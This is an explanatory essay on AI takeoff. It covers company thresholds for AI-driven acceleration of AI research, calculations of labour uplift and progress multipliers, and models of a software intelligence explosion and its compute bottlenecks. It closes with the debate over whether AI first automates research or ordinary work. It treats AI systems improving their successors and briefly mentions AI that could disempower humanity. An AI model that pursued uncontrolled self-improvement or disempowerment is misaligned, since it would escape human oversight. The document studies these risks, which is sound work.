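- Progress is also twice as fast as Anthropic would expect it to be without such help.
- A substantial part of the doubling plausibly comes from automating research or engineering, and not from other causes such as more staff or more chips.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

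A test that detects only the full replacement of human researchers could miss the start of takeoff, because AI could substantially speed up AI R&D before automating all of it. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report partly for overlooking this possibility.

Benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind them has finished, so a company that waits for the scores will act late. A threshold that depends on what the company expects gives earlier warning, but outsiders can't check it without seeing the forecasts. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, on the basis of what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it is plausible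 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in July.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, at a pace OpenAI can sustain for several months. OpenAI won't deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and it also requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model. OpenAI was still applying these levels to new models in 2026.

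The post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that a fivefold speedup is too permissive when Anthropic uses a twofold one. It adds that OpenAI hasn't defined a generational improvement or specified how many months "several" means. The lack of a definition for a generational improvement is hard to defend, since a company can decide for itself which release counts as a new generation. The post proposes a replacement that outsiders could check. OpenAI would halt when AI succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months, and an independent body would do the measuring.

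The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is closer to Anthropic's policy. One of its levels is for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 pace. Another is for AI that could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost.

### Three speeds that people confuse

A researcher who says that AI has made their work twice as fast hasn't said that AI progress is twice as fast. There are three different speeds here:

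- **Labour uplift** is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they now do with it.
- **The speed of software progress** is how fast algorithms, data and training methods improve, compared with their old pace.
- **The progress multiplier** is the speed of AI progress as a whole with AI's help, divided by what it would be without that help.

Only the last of these is closely related to the company thresholds. Anthropic warns that doubling the rate of progress is "not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity. In its example, a company in a normal year triples the computing power it uses for training and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, so its effective compute, the product of the two, grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, so effective compute has to grow 81-fold.

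If the supply of chips still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in a year instead of three times. That is three years of software progress in one. In general, if computing power normally contributes c to yearly progress and software contributes s, both measured in doublings, then doubling the total through software alone means speeding software up by a factor of

2 + c/s

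With equal contributions this is 3, and if software normally contributes twice as much as computing power it is 2.5.

### Cotra's calculation

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses this reasoning to work out how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled AI progress at Anthropic. She was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Cotra works at METR but had no part in that assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence.

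She starts with a doubling of overall progress. This would require software progress to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, but she widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's contribution to it are both uncertain.

She then turns software progress into labour. Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. If labour and computing power for experiments are equally important, a simple model makes software progress proportional to

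√(labour × experiment compute)

With the same chips, four times the labour doubles the speed of software progress and nine times the labour triples it. So the labour uplift has to be between 4 and 9.

Lastly, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each new improvement takes more work. Before AI helped much, companies kept up a steady pace by hiring more people and buying more chips. They can't hire fast enough to keep up a doubled pace, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to maintain it. After several months, she thinks the uplift needed may be about 10.

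An uplift of 10 speeds up research much more than a tenfold increase in staff would, because a larger team has to divide up the work, wait for one another and hold meetings. Cotra compares the uplift to a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day that passes outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research that much by hiring any number of people.

The table applies the same steps to other speeds. It assumes that software and computing power normally contribute equally to progress, and that labour and experiment compute matter equally. It leaves out the extra uplift needed once the easy ideas have been found.

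| Progress multiplier | Speed of software progress | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 9 | 81 |

Using AI to double researchers' speed therefore speeds up overall progress by only about 20%. On these assumptions, reaching OpenAI's fivefold threshold would take about nine times as much labour uplift as reaching Anthropic's twofold one, though the comparison is loose because the two thresholds use different baselines.

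The last column depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiment compute matter equally. Making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast needs an uplift of about 3 to 5 if labour has two-thirds of the weight, and 8 to 27 if it has one-third. Cotra calls her figure of 10 very uncertain, though she notes that it is close to the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report. Lifland and colleagues point out that the staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, so their reports support her figure less than they appear to.

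### The software intelligence explosion

A doubling of AI progress would be important in itself, but it would matter more if it led to further doublings. In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI improves its own software, without more computing hardware. Further doublings are most likely to come quickly from software, because a company can use a better model for research almost as soon as it has one, while a better chip takes years to design and manufacture.

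In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen once AI could do all the work of developing AI, from choosing research questions to training new systems. They argue that a company could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would be much faster from the start.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many AI researchers OpenAI could run. The company has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. In one set of tests, models generated about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that gave them up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, though the paper allows for the number being ten times higher or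 lower. Even 2 million would be far more than the few thousand human researchers at the leading companies. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power than today's models, and OpenAI would have to give research all the chips that now serve its customers.

A huge workforce makes progress fast, but it doesn't necessarily make progress accelerate. Each software improvement gives the company a larger or more capable AI workforce, which speeds up research, but it also leaves fewer easy ideas to find, which slows research down. Progress accelerates only if the first effect is stronger.

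Eth and Davidson measure the balance with r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Suppose that AI does all the research and that doubling software quality doubles the AI workforce. If r is 1, each doubling of quality takes twice as much research as the last, but the workforce is also twice as large, so each doubling takes the same amount of time.

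If r is 2, each doubling takes only 1.4 times as much research as the last. The doubled workforce finishes it in 71% of the time, the one after that in 71% of that, and so on. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research as the last, so it takes twice as long even with twice the workforce, and progress fades. In general, each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. This is less than 1 whenever r is greater than 1, which is why 1 is the dividing line.

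### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson did this for several areas of machine learning and computer science, measuring effort by the number of human researchers. They concluded that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which would put r above 1. In their model, the first AI systems that can fully automate AI research could produce dramatically better systems within months.

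Chan and colleagues rely on a 2025 analysis by Ho and Whitfill, which covers three areas of AI research and gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and two of them include values below 1, so the data favour an explosion but are far from establishing one. Eth and Davidson both co-wrote the 2026 paper, so it isn't an independent check on their earlier work.

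The paper also works out how fast things might go. It describes software progress with the equation

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) · E^λ

where A is the quality of software and E is research labour. The exponent λ describes how much more labour speeds up research, β describes how fast ideas get harder to find, and r is λ divided by β. With full automation, E grows in proportion to A. Averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling of quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, which is about today's pace, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. A year's worth of today's progress would then take five weeks.

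A λ of 1.40 is odd, however, because it means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of research. Growth economists usually assume the pace would less than double, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the calculation gives about 23 months instead of 17, which would still be extremely fast. The calculation also starts from today's pace, so it leaves out the initial jump from adding millions of automated researchers.

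A more serious problem is that computing power grew greatly over the years these estimates cover, and some software improvements work well only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. Chan and colleagues therefore warn that some of the progress attributed to software research in estimates of r may have depended on more chips. If experiment compute had grown as fast as research labour and mattered as much, labour would account for only half the progress. Estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would then fall to between 0.6 and 0.95, too low to sustain a software intelligence explosion.

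The estimates of r may also be too low. Most ignore improvements made after a model's main training run, which have been large. They also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a greater number of AI researchers, even though no number of mediocre researchers may be able to replace one genius. Counting how many people publish papers, as Ho and Whitfill do, can overstate or understate how fast effort has grown, and nobody knows the combined effect of all these errors.

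### How scarce chips could limit research

The simplest versions of r leave out computing power entirely. Economists would add it with a formula in which the elasticity of substitution is constant. Let L be research labour, C the computing power for experiments, and S the speed of software progress, all set to 1 at the start. With equal weights,

S = (½·Lᵖ + ½·Cᵖ)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is 1, the formula turns into the square root that Cotra uses. When it is lower, chips limit research more severely. The table shows the speed of software progress when labour increases and the number of chips stays the same.

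| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Small differences in σ greatly change how much labour a speedup needs. At 0.7, tripling the speed of software progress takes about 26 times the labour instead of 9. A fivefold speedup of AI progress, like the one in OpenAI's threshold, would need software progress nine times as fast, which no amount of labour could achieve without more chips for experiments. At 0.5, even tripling the speed of software progress would be impossible without more chips.

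If AI labour has doubled the pace of AI progress at any company, the table implies that either σ isn't very low or experiments matter less than the equal weights suggest. Evidence of acceleration would therefore be some evidence against a tight compute bottleneck, though weaker evidence if the company had also given its researchers many more chips.

Estimates of σ for AI research conflict. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), fitted two versions of this kind of formula to data from AI companies. Labour and computing power were good substitutes in one version, but not in the other, which accounts for the growing size of the best models. If they are good substitutes, AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. Chan and colleagues conclude that a software intelligence explosion isn't possible if useful experiments have to grow in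 proportion to the largest training runs.

So the disagreement is mostly about how large an experiment has to be. Suppose algorithms become ten times as efficient. The same chips can then run ten times as many experiments of a given size. But the company's best model also becomes more powerful, and if researchers can learn about it only from proportionally larger experiments, they can run no more of them than before.

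There is evidence for both views. For years researchers have predicted how large models will perform by extrapolating from small ones, and AI might get better at this. AI systems doing research could also choose their experiments more carefully, or look for improvements that need few experiments or none. But small experiments would have led researchers to greatly underestimate the transformer. Outsiders can't settle the question, because they don't know how companies divide their research budgets among people, experiments and running these AI systems. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report this information.

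### Training time and other delays

A company with plenty of chips still has to train each new model before it can help with research. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more. When Lifland and colleagues added training time to their model of takeoff, very fast takeoffs became less likely.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows why this delay matters. When r is greater than 1, the simplest equations imply that AI's abilities will become infinite on a particular date. Nobody expects that literally, but it makes the last stage before any physical limit look almost instantaneous. Ord points out that growth to infinity requires the generation time, the time it takes to get from one AI to its successor, to shrink rapidly towards zero. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, growth can still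 be faster than exponential, but abilities won't become infinite on any date. Ord expects such a period of acceleration to end when developers can no longer shorten the generation time.

Companies can reduce training time to some extent by training an existing model further instead of starting again, and better algorithms can make each training run quicker. Eth and Davidson think workarounds like these may allow an explosion despite the delays. But a company that shortens its training runs also loses some of the benefit of its chips.

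Tasks that AI can't do could also be an obstacle. Davidson and other economists found in 2026 that automating research on both software and chips fast enough could in principle overcome this obstacle. But nobody has good data on which research tasks AI will automate last, or how much those tasks would slow down the rest.

### Naam's objection

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) calculates from current data that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, and stronger still to run away. He accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, and he still expects progress to be incredibly fast compared with almost any other technology.

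He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, and that impressive numbers, such as how much code AI writes, translate into much smaller gains in progress. Keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources, so companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. When he published this in September 2026, he saw no sign that progress was accelerating. He admits he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

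Naam's point about resources is a good one, and Cotra's calculation includes the same mechanism. Both think that AI must help researchers more and more just to keep progress at a constant speed. They disagree about how much it helps now and how quickly that help is growing.

Evidence against his claim that nothing was accelerating came six weeks later, when METR reported that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Cotra reads METR's report as saying that AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued, and says that naively extrapolating this acceleration would give superintelligence within a year. But this is a year of data from one company, with most of the supporting evidence withheld, and a single doubling of the pace can't show that the loop would sustain itself.

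The best reply to Naam is that the loop's current strength is a poor guide to its future strength. People still do a good deal of the research, so a better AI speeds up only part of it. By Davidson's formula for partly automated work, AI that does half the research tasks at least doubles the team's output, while AI that does 99% of them raises it at least a hundredfold, so the loop strengthens most as automation nears completion. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Cunningham and other economists that supports Naam's view of the present but not of the future. It found that the gains from automating AI R&D haven't yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it.

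But the reply doesn't refute Naam. If r is below 1 or chips are a tight bottleneck, even full automation won't sustain the loop, and the evidence allows for both. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) also challenges the idea that full automation is close, comparing benchmark trends with records of real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths implied by the benchmarks are 33 times those AI manages at OpenAI and 41 times those it manages at Google. This gap is a strong reason to distrust forecasts that simply extend the benchmark trends, but it is little evidence of what would happen once AI could do the research.

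### Whether a speedup that fades counts

Anthropic considered a related case when it revised its policy in July 2026. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, because easy ideas were running out, and AI brings it back to the old pace. The progress multiplier would be 2, but progress would not have accelerated. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't meet its threshold, even if the multiplier were very large, because the trend might continue as before. It wants the threshold to mark the beginning of dramatic self-improvement, which it admits has been hard to define.

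That is reasonable for a criterion meant to mark the start of takeoff, but the threshold would give no warning that a company in this position depended on AI for half its progress, with all the risks of letting AI systems build their successors. Safety rules for internal use of AI should probably depend on how much research AI does, whether or not progress has accelerated.

A real acceleration that later fades is a harder case. Suppose, for illustration, that r is 0.7 and that full automation immediately makes software progress ten times as fast. Software quality used to double every 4.5 months, so the first doubling now takes about two weeks. Each later doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before. Within 13 months, software quality has doubled eight times and progress has slowed to roughly the old pace. By the definition of r, this explosion has fizzled, even though it produced eight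 doublings that would have taken three years at the old pace.

Whether such a burst counts as takeoff should depend on where AI was when it began and how far it got. If AI started at about human level, three years of progress in one year might well take it far beyond that, and a later slowdown would be a poor reason to say takeoff never happened. If the burst ended with AI still unable to do much of what skilled people do, it would look more like a false start. Every explosion has to fade eventually because, as Chan and colleagues point out, there are physical limits to how good software can get, so r must fall below 1 at some point.

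Some sceptics of fast takeoff expect something like the milder version. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, argues in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a fast takeoff, though he still expects a year or more of rapid progress. The economics writer Noah Smith, introducing Naam's essay, was agnostic about an explosion and doubted that the question mattered much in practice. He expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike either way. Even if he is right about 2040, governments and safety researchers would have far less time to prepare if most of the change came in a single year.

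A software explosion that fades might be only the first stage. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes two slower feedback loops. In the first, AI designs better chips, and in the second, it also automates the factories that make them. These loops would start more gradually, but they could speed up AI progress even if the software loop had stalled, because the supply of chips would no longer be fixed.

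## Economic arguments about whether AI will first do ordinary work or research

Feedback loops that run through chip design and factories would need AI to do a lot of ordinary work, from running machine tools to chasing late deliveries. Some researchers think this kind of work will matter more than AI research at every stage of takeoff. Others expect AI companies to use their first human-level systems for AI research before deploying them in most of the economy.

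The two sides often talk past each other, because the debate runs together four questions:

- Which use of AI is worth the most, to the world or to the company that owns the AI?
- Which work can AI learn to do first?
- Which use would an AI developer choose, with bills to pay and rivals to beat?
- Does "first" mean the first copies of a human-level system, or most of the copies?

Different ways of measuring whether AI did research or ordinary work first can give different answers. A company might lend the first thousand copies of a new model to its own researchers for a month, then rent a million copies to banks and law firms. The first copies would have done research, even though most copies did ordinary work. Medical research could also turn out to be the most valuable thing AI ever does and still be among the last jobs it learns, because it involves physical work such as handling tissue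 samples.

### Why Erdil and Barnett expect ordinary work to dominate

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that AI will be more valuable for ordinary work than for research, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They were responding to the heads of the leading AI companies, who tend to talk about cured diseases and faster science. Erdil and Barnett accept that automating all R&D and nothing else would add at least a few percentage points a year to economic growth, but they deny that this would be the best use of the technology.

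Erdil and Barnett start with the sources of past growth. Between 1988 and 2022, American labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by about 1.9% a year. About 0.8 points of that came from total factor productivity, which is growth in output that more labour and more capital don't explain. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes only 0.2 points to R&D that private firms paid for. Public R&D is a smaller part of total R&D, but its benefits spread further, and they use a 2023 estimate by Fieldhouse and Mertens to credit it with another 0.2 points. So R&D explains about 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or roughly a fifth.

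About half of the growth came from giving each worker more machines, buildings and other capital. Much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of good methods between firms. The US invests about five times as much in capital as in private R&D (about $5 trillion a year compared with $1 trillion), and capital accounts for about five times as much growth.

Erdil and Barnett then compare the elasticities of output with respect to labour and R&D, meaning the percentage by which output rises when each input rises by 1%. The elasticity for labour in the US is around 0.6, and they put the figure for R&D at about a fifth of that. Doubling labour would therefore raise output by about 50%, while doubling R&D would raise it by about 9%. The economy also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They argue that if AI can do any job, it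 will create the most value in the work that accounts for most of the wage bill. The larger economy could then buy more capital and gain more from learning by doing, so growth might reach ten times its present rate without much help from formal research.

National statistics may understate what R&D contributes. Erdil and Barnett checked this with figures from Bloom and colleagues (2020), who assume that R&D drives all growth in total factor productivity. This assumption raises the elasticity for R&D to about 0.3, which is still only half the elasticity for labour.

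A company with only a few AI workers to place might draw a different conclusion from these numbers. If output responds five times as strongly to labour as to R&D, but the economy has 20 times as much labour, one extra researcher adds about four times as much to output as one extra worker elsewhere. With the higher elasticity of 0.3, the researcher adds ten times as much. Both ratios are too high, because they credit researchers with what laboratories and equipment contribute, and the benefits of research can take years to arrive. Still, the figures are weaker evidence about where the first AI workers should go than about where most will end up.

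Another reason Erdil and Barnett expect companies to choose ordinary work is that a company keeps only a small part of the benefit of its research. Other firms copy a discovery or build on it, whereas a company that rents out an AI accountant collects a fee for every hour of accounting. This is true of most industries, but it applies less to an AI developer's research on AI, since the developer can keep a better training method secret for a while and use it in everything it sells.

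### Is research hard to automate?

Erdil and Barnett argue that research takes much more than reasoning, which bears on which work AI can learn first. They went through 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists and judged that six need only abstract reasoning, meaning skill with language, logic, mathematics or code. These six include writing journal articles and applying for grants, but only one of the five tasks that the survey rates as most important, standardising drug dosages and manufacturing procedures. The other four most important tasks are handling toxic materials safely, evaluating the effects of drugs and microorganisms, planning studies of disease, and preparing and analysing tissue samples.

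They also had OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations. Much of the work needed physical presence or complicated computer use. An AI that could do all of it, working with colleagues on projects lasting months, could presumably do many routine jobs too. So they reject the idea that AI will "first automate science, then automate everything else".

This argument is convincing for medicine but much weaker for AI research, where researchers don't have to prepare tissue samples and can operate their equipment, a data centre, from a keyboard. The argument also concerns *full* automation. AI that handled only the six reasoning tasks would still save medical scientists a lot of time, and such tasks make up a larger share of AI research.

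Erdil and Barnett make a separate argument about AI research, based on the shortage of chips for experiments. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that if researchers' effort were the only input, a software intelligence explosion would be about as likely as not. Erdil and Barnett doubt that it is. Among the software fields they looked at, AI has had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest progress in software, with each increasing about three- to fourfold a year. That match suggests experiments matter, though it doesn't establish whether more researchers could make up for fewer experiments.

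They admit that nobody has a good estimate of how easily labour and experiments can substitute for each other in AI research, so they turn to other industries. In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is 0.7 by one estimate. If labour and experiments were as hard to substitute for each other in AI research, they calculate that an explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient. Their argument is therefore about what to assume until a good estimate exists.

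They also point out that decades of better programming tools, and more recently AI coding assistants, had not caused explosive progress in science. That was a fair observation in early 2025, though critics said at the time that the assistants had only just become good and that few organisations had adapted to them. The observation has since become much less convincing. By January 2026, AI systems were increasingly integral to research at the leading AI companies, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026).

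### A takeoff everyone can see

If Erdil and Barnett are right, takeoff will be "diffuse and salient". It will be diffuse because automation will change a large share of the economy instead of a few research jobs, and salient because people will notice it, mostly by losing work.

They expect growth in computing power to keep expanding the range of tasks AI can do. Companies would put AI to work on those tasks, and several waves of automation would disrupt the labour market before explosive growth began. Even then, they expect AI to speed up science mainly by doing supporting work, such as building the infrastructure experiments rely on, rather than by replacing scientists.

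Erdil and Barnett think voters will have lived through years of disruption before AI becomes overwhelming, whereas in many takeoff stories the public barely pays attention until then. So they think nobody should plan on public opinion staying as it is. They also advise workers to prepare for AI taking over jobs over several years or even decades, not in a single sudden event. They expect AI companies to profit more from software that can do standard office work than from models that reason like Nobel laureates in biology.

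The prediction can be tested because it implies that employment should change a great deal before AI progress speeds up much. In October 2026, METR found that AI capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, which counts somewhat against the prediction if AI caused most of the speedup. But Erdil and Barnett could reply that one company's progress is not explosive growth, and that customers paid for many of the chips.

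### Why AI research might come first

The simplest argument that AI will do research first is that AI research requires little physical work. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, Davidson said that most of the work of advancing AI is "stuff that you can do on your laptop". Somebody has to stack chips in the data centre, but he thinks there is little work like that. In his main scenario in 2023, AI first makes AI researchers about five times as productive, and not long afterwards it can do everything that staff at OpenAI and DeepMind do remotely.

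Computers can also check much of the work, such as whether a program passes its tests or a new training method lowers a model's error rate. A developer can therefore generate millions of practice problems and reward the model for correct answers, which is much harder to do for a job like managing a school. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) relies on this in its scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain. The company's model is good at many things but especially good at AI research, partly because coding gives quick feedback and partly because the model can learn from OpenBrain's own code.

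OpenBrain is also the first to use its own models. A developer can give a new model to its researchers as soon as it works, see where it fails, and train the next version to do better. Davidson expects AI's impact on AI research to follow its capabilities fairly closely.

Finally, a lead in research can compound. In *AI 2027*, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster in early 2026. A company that kept this up for a year would gain six months of algorithmic progress on a rival with no such help, and it could use its better models to widen the gap. Renting AI workers to insurance companies brings in money, but that money improves the next model only after the company spends it on chips or staff.

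Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* argues that a company that thinks it can automate AI research may prefer to improve its best model rather than sell it. Eventually the returns to more research fall, perhaps after the company has built superhuman AI, and it then has a strong reason to sell. The economy could go from having little AI to having a lot of superhuman AI almost at once.

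But he doesn't think this is the most likely course, although he is one of the main proponents of the research-first view. He expects AI to do trillions of dollars' worth of ordinary work before the most dangerous systems arrive. He put only about a 15% chance on AI adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy, not counting its work in AI research, before some AI could disempower humanity. Adding $3 trillion a year corresponds to automating about 6% of cognitive tasks. He argues that even companies that put research first would want some revenue and something to show investors, and that other companies might specialise in AI for ordinary work.

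In the *AI 2027* scenario, research gets the best models first, but some ordinary workers feel the effects of AI earlier. In late 2026, months before OpenBrain fully automates coding, it releases a cheap model that disrupts the job market for junior programmers. It keeps its next two models for its own research, and releases a smaller version of the second in July 2027, once rivals have started selling something comparable.

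The scenario also takes only about a year to get from automated coding to superintelligence. Lifland, who co-wrote it, gave a median of two years in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), and put roughly a 20% chance on ten years or more. The longer this stage takes, the more ordinary work AI will do before it ends, so expecting slower progress can alone bring someone much closer to Erdil and Barnett's view.

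### Automating science through many products

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of Open Philanthropy, proposed a milestone that doesn't clearly belong to either side. He describes AI that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, which he calls PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". He argues that PASTA would be enough to transform the world and could be narrower than general intelligence. For example, it could invent a better battery without being good at selling houses.

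PASTA matters because ideas come from minds, and the number of human minds grows slowly. It could create the same kind of feedback loop as automated AI research, but across all of science and technology.

Karnofsky doesn't expect one company to automate science in a single project. Different systems might learn to write papers, design experiments or plan manufacturing. Others might judge whether a paper is original or contains mistakes, and their verdicts could help train the systems that write papers. "Manager" AIs would assign the work. Each system could have "its own revenue model", and together the systems would eventually be able to do everything in science that once needed a person.

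On this path, customers pay for the automation of research one product at a time. A drug company that buys software to screen molecules does so for ordinary commercial reasons, but it also pays for a piece of PASTA. This makes it hard to say whether AI did ordinary work or research first.

PASTA is much broader than automating AI research, though, because it covers every science. So Erdil and Barnett's list of laboratory tasks is a better argument against early PASTA than against early automation of AI research. A company might automate its own AI researchers years before anyone could automate a biology lab, and might then use the automated researchers to automate the lab.

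### Gradual for researchers, abrupt for everyone else

In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, the AI researcher Daniel Paleka (2025) thinks the speed of automation will depend on whose job it is. According to Paleka, every company serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate AI research, and has little reason to automate any other job yet, except to earn money or to attract investors and staff.

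AI companies are therefore always looking to automate AI research. As soon as a model can take over part of it, someone will make that happen, so progress should look fairly steady. Other jobs will get their attention later. Paleka expects a year or two in which public models do much worse than they could at tasks unrelated to AI research, because the best engineers are busy with that research. When the companies turn to those other jobs, automation will come quickly. A teacher or novelist might notice little change for years and then a lot in one year.

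He thinks this also explains why people disagree about how fast AI is moving. In 2025 coding agents were basically the only competent agents, so only people whose working day resembled an AI researcher's felt the change.

Paleka thinks an AI that is poor at doing research by itself could still greatly speed up a company's research. Companies can train models to write code from loose instructions, fix experiments that crash, and spot odd patterns in the data. These tasks take up a lot of researchers' time, and there are plenty of examples to train on because researchers already do them at a keyboard, where a company can record every step. Judging which ideas are worth trying is harder to teach, because the results are sparse and come long after the idea.

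For that reason he prefers to measure how fast a company as a whole improves, rather than what a model can do, how productive a researcher is, or what happens in the economy. Of these, only the company can find its own bottlenecks, train models to remove them, and immediately use the gain in the next round.

There is some evidence against Paleka's prediction that the change will be abrupt. HyperAI's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026) reports that a team at MIT led by Neil Thompson and Matthias Mertens examined thousands of real tasks from across the US economy and found that AI's abilities were rising steadily. If companies were neglecting most jobs, one might expect progress there to lag and then jump. But Paleka expects the jump to come after AI research is fully automated, and the study covers years when it was nowhere near that. The study also measures what AI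 can do rather than how much employers use it, so adoption could still be sudden.

Paleka's view of how much warning people will get is incompatible with Erdil and Barnett's. Employment statistics will show takeoff coming if ordinary work changes in successive waves, but they may show almost nothing until very late if ordinary work changes after AI research has finished changing.

### Replies to Erdil and Barnett, and Barnett's answers

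Several critics replied to the essay when it came out, mostly by adding considerations it had left out, such as wages. The first human-level AI may be so expensive to run that it is worth using only in highly paid jobs. If an AI worker costs $300 an hour, nobody will use it to replace a clerk who earns $30 an hour. But a researcher who earns $1 million a year costs about $500 an hour, so using the AI for that job would save money. This argument applies to the first copies and gets weaker as AI gets cheaper.

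Mistakes also matter less in research than in most work. A surgeon has to be reliable every time, while a scientist can do very well with nine bad ideas and one brilliant one. Research may therefore suit early AI, which may be brilliant only now and then. Very intelligent researchers also seem far more productive than average ones, and this gap is smaller in most other jobs, so AI that is slightly cleverer than people might be worth much more in research than in other work.

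Another reply is that historical figures for R&D reflect the limits of human scientists. Scientists take nearly three decades to raise and train, can think hard for only a few hours a day, and can keep only so much in mind. AI would remove these limits, so the old relationship between research spending and growth might no longer hold. This is plausible, but it could also apply to ordinary work, since managers and engineers have the same limits.

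Some critics objected to measuring value by output at all, because a cure for cancer would be worth far more to people than it adds to GDP. Barnett replied that they had misread the claim, which is about elasticities: automating R&D alone would raise output by significantly less than automating labour broadly. This does not imply that technological progress matters less than other things, he said. Besides R&D, progress depends on infrastructure, tools and all the people who build and use a new technology, and broad automation would provide these.

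Others suspected that the argument came from doubt that AI would become very capable. Barnett answered that he does expect AI to match or surpass people at nearly all tasks in the long run, but that this doesn't determine which use of it will be worth more. He is right, because an AI that can do everything can do accounting as well as research, and there is much more accounting to do.

His answers are weaker against the argument about power. A country that automated research on AI, chips, weapons and hacking would gain an advantage over its rivals even if those fields made up a small part of its economy. Governments under pressure might push for these uses before uses in retail. Erdil and Barnett's essay is about economic value, and it could be correct about that even if research determined who controls the technology.

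Some people who share their conclusion go further and argue that AI can't become good at solving problems without encountering them. On this view, a company can't build superintelligence by running experiments in a data centre, because its systems first have to do ordinary work in hospitals, courts and factories and learn slowly from what goes wrong. It isn't clear how much of that experience a developer could replace with simulations or records of human work.

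### Dividing 100,000 AI workers

A developer doesn't have to choose one use for all its AI. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how it might divide them.

Suppose a developer has enough computing power to run 100,000 AI workers, each doing as much as one skilled person. It can rent them to customers or use them for research on its next model. The first worker rented out adds $100,000 a year to revenue, and the amount added by one more worker falls by $500 for every thousand rented, because the customers who will pay most buy first. The first worker used for research adds $170,000 a year in future profits, and the amount added by one more falls by $3,500 for every thousand used, because the AI researchers need the same chips for their experiments and tend to have similar ideas.

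The developer does best when one more AI worker is worth the same in both uses. Otherwise it could gain by moving one across. If r is the number in research, in thousands, and values are in thousands of dollars, that happens when

100 − 0.5 × (100 − r) = 170 − 3.5 × r

The answer is r = 30, so the developer uses 30,000 AI workers for research and rents out 70,000. One more AI worker would be worth $65,000 a year in either use.

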